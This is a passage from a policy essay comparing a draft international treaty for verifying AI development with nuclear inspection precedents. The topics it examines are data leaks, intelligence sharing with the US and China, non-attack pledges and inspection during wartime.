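The draft's main secrecy clause closely resembles the one in Iran's safeguards agreement. The technical body must take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, and inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information. But the draft expressly prohibits only one kind of disclosure, which is revealing a whistleblower's identity. It sets no penalty for an employee who leaks inspection data and no procedure for investigating one. The head of the technical body may also publish detailed information about tested models if this might reduce the chance of human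 extinction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with secrecy.

They cite the Agency as a precedent, saying its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Baker quotes a 1998 Agency history that reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970 and no complaint of one from an inspected government. That record is badly out of date, because Iran has complained many times since, and Iranian officials obtained confidential Agency papers between 2004 and 2006.

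Penalties deter insiders from leaking only if investigators can catch those who do. The logs in the draft would help by showing who had access to a file before it leaked. An inspectorate could also vary the wording or layout slightly in each reader's copy. If the Agency had marked its papers this way, the ones that Israel found in the Tehran warehouse might have shown whose copies had reached Iran.

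These measures address real leaks by staff. They would reassure a suspicious host only if it trusted the investigators, so the host might need to choose one of the investigators itself. Neither kind of evidence would help much against a government that received the information officially and used it to plan an attack.

### Two governments that see everything

The draft would officially give the United States and China information on a scale that Iran has never faced. Each country would run its own verification effort, built on its intelligence services. The technical body must give both countries all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered, including monitoring data and inspection results. The draft also openly lets countries use intelligence resources for inspections, whereas Iran only alleged that the Agency's inspectors included spies.

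Under the draft, inspectors can't remove data from a training site, but the technical body can demand copies of the model, including its weights, during and after training. Another article says that countries will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft does not explain how the technical body could keep that promise while withholding nothing from Washington and Beijing.

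The draft also authorises attacks. If there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of its rules, a member may sabotage the work by cyberattack or destroy the chips by military force, as a last resort. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. They note that gathering chips in declared buildings would make them easier to disable.

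For a third country, the information would therefore go directly to two of the governments most able to attack it. In the rule B > p × d × L, the chance p that data reaches a possible attacker becomes 1. With the invented values used earlier, B = 10 and L = 100, the country should accept inspection only if the data would raise an attack's chance of success by less than 10 percentage points. Staying out would also be dangerous, because non-members could not buy AI chips from members and could still be attacked.

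Scher and colleagues are probably right that the United States and China will insist on checking compliance themselves. The arrangement might even work between those two countries, since each would learn about the other and could retaliate. The draft also allows for fewer visits by foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring at sites that matter to national security. But that would not protect a third country, because the monitoring data would go to the same two governments.

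### Promises not to attack

A leak matters less if the host believes a promise not to attack inspected sites, but such a promise does not prevent leaks or show that none has happened.

International law only partly protects nuclear sites from attack. The 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions cover nuclear power stations, with exceptions, but not enrichment plants. In 1987 the Agency's General Conference adopted a resolution noting the "urgency of concluding an international agreement" against armed attacks on nuclear installations, according to *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024). Negotiators in Geneva had already drafted provisions for such a treaty, including some for sites under safeguards, but the talks went no further. African states banned such attacks in their 1996 nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty. At the General Conference in September 2025, Iran proposed a new resolution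 against attacks but withdrew it before a vote.

India and Pakistan have kept a promise of this kind for more than three decades. Pakistan sought it after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, because Pakistan feared that India might do the same to its enrichment plant. They signed the agreement on 31 December 1988. Each promises not to damage the other's nuclear sites or help anyone else to do so, and on 1 January every year each gives the other a list of its sites with their latitude and longitude. The two countries had fought each other for four days less than eight months before the exchange due on 1 January 2026, but they still exchanged lists that day, for the 35th time in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

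The lists have survived partly because they reveal little. They contain no floor plans, stock figures or names, and neither government publishes them. Each country also decides what to list. Both have questioned whether the other's list is complete, but the agreement provides no way to check, as NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes.

During the negotiations with India, Pakistan proposed a clause on regular contacts to help carry out the agreement. Pakistan dropped the proposal because India feared that it would lead to inspections, according to Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*. The agreement therefore produces no inspection data, which makes it a poor test of whether a promise can protect such data.

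Retaliation probably matters even more. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in Vienna that if India attacked the sites near Islamabad, Pakistan would strike those in Mumbai. Critics such as Toby Dalton, an American nuclear policy analyst, argue that deterrence is what prevents attacks now and that satellites have made the lists obsolete. Mehmood replies that the promise still obliges commanders to get political approval before attacking a nuclear site, and that the yearly exchange lets the two governments reassure each other when other channels have closed. Both explanations fit the record, since neither country has attacked the other's nuclear sites. Another critic worries that the coordinates would help with a surprise attack, but they add little to what a satellite shows.

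Iran's position is different. Israel and the United States wanted to destroy its enrichment plants, so a promise not to attack them would have required giving up that aim. A promise that applied only while Iran obeyed its safeguards agreement might have been easier for them to make. But the Board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, so that promise would have lapsed the day before the bombing began.

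The United States and China are closer to the position of India and Pakistan. They could exchange lists of their largest data centres, which satellites can see anyway, and promise not to attack them. The promise would have to cover cyberattacks as well as bombing. The India–Pakistan agreement is worded broadly enough to cover both, but Mehmood recommends a separate, explicit ban on cyberattacks.

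### Inspection during a crisis

Under START I, either side could suspend almost the whole verification system in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them. According to Baker, the treaty set no limit on how often or for how long, though the two sides agreed to do it only rarely. Each country could decide for itself because the other had the same right.

Iran says its safeguards agreement has no provisions for war. The agreement doesn't specify whether visits continue under bombardment or who decides when they resume, so Iran and the Agency could each claim the right to decide.

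Iran's reported conditions for full cooperation included a guarantee against further attacks. Rauf, a former Agency official, points out that other governments could credibly give such a guarantee only after the Agency had accounted for Iran's nuclear material. Each side was therefore waiting for the other to act first.

A treaty could set many of the rules for inspection during an attack in advance. Inspectors would stop visiting when an attack began, but seals and cameras that send nothing out could stay in place, because they put no inspector at risk and give the attacker no live information. The host could write its report on the damage and leave it sealed with a neutral government until the fighting ended, which would protect the contents from an attacker that sits on the Board.

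A fixed time limit could then determine when inspectors return. If the limit had been 60 days from the end of the attacks on 24 June 2025, inspectors would have been due at the bombed sites by 23 August. Rauf warns of unexploded weapons and toxic uranium compounds there, so a neutral safety team would need the power to extend the deadline, but only because of danger at the sites. Iran could still have refused entry, but it would have been harder to present bargaining as caution. The attackers could also abuse the rule by striking again every few weeks, which would restart the 60 days each time.

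This kind of rule partly protects against leaks, because the sealed report and the silent cameras keep fresh information from the attacker. The deadline only keeps a temporary suspension from becoming permanent, and doesn't address leaks or the suspicion of them.

The AI draft has no article on inspection during an attack. An attack must end once the member states certify that the forbidden work has stopped, or once the attacker decides that the threat is over, but the draft doesn't explain how inspectors would get into a bombed data centre to check. Unlike nuclear safeguards, the draft requires owners to switch off their chips if the technical body can't verify what the chips are doing. A power meter could help confirm that they stay off. But a hostile government could use this rule to force a data centre to shut down, along with any civilian services that depend on it, by making the site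 too dangerous to inspect.
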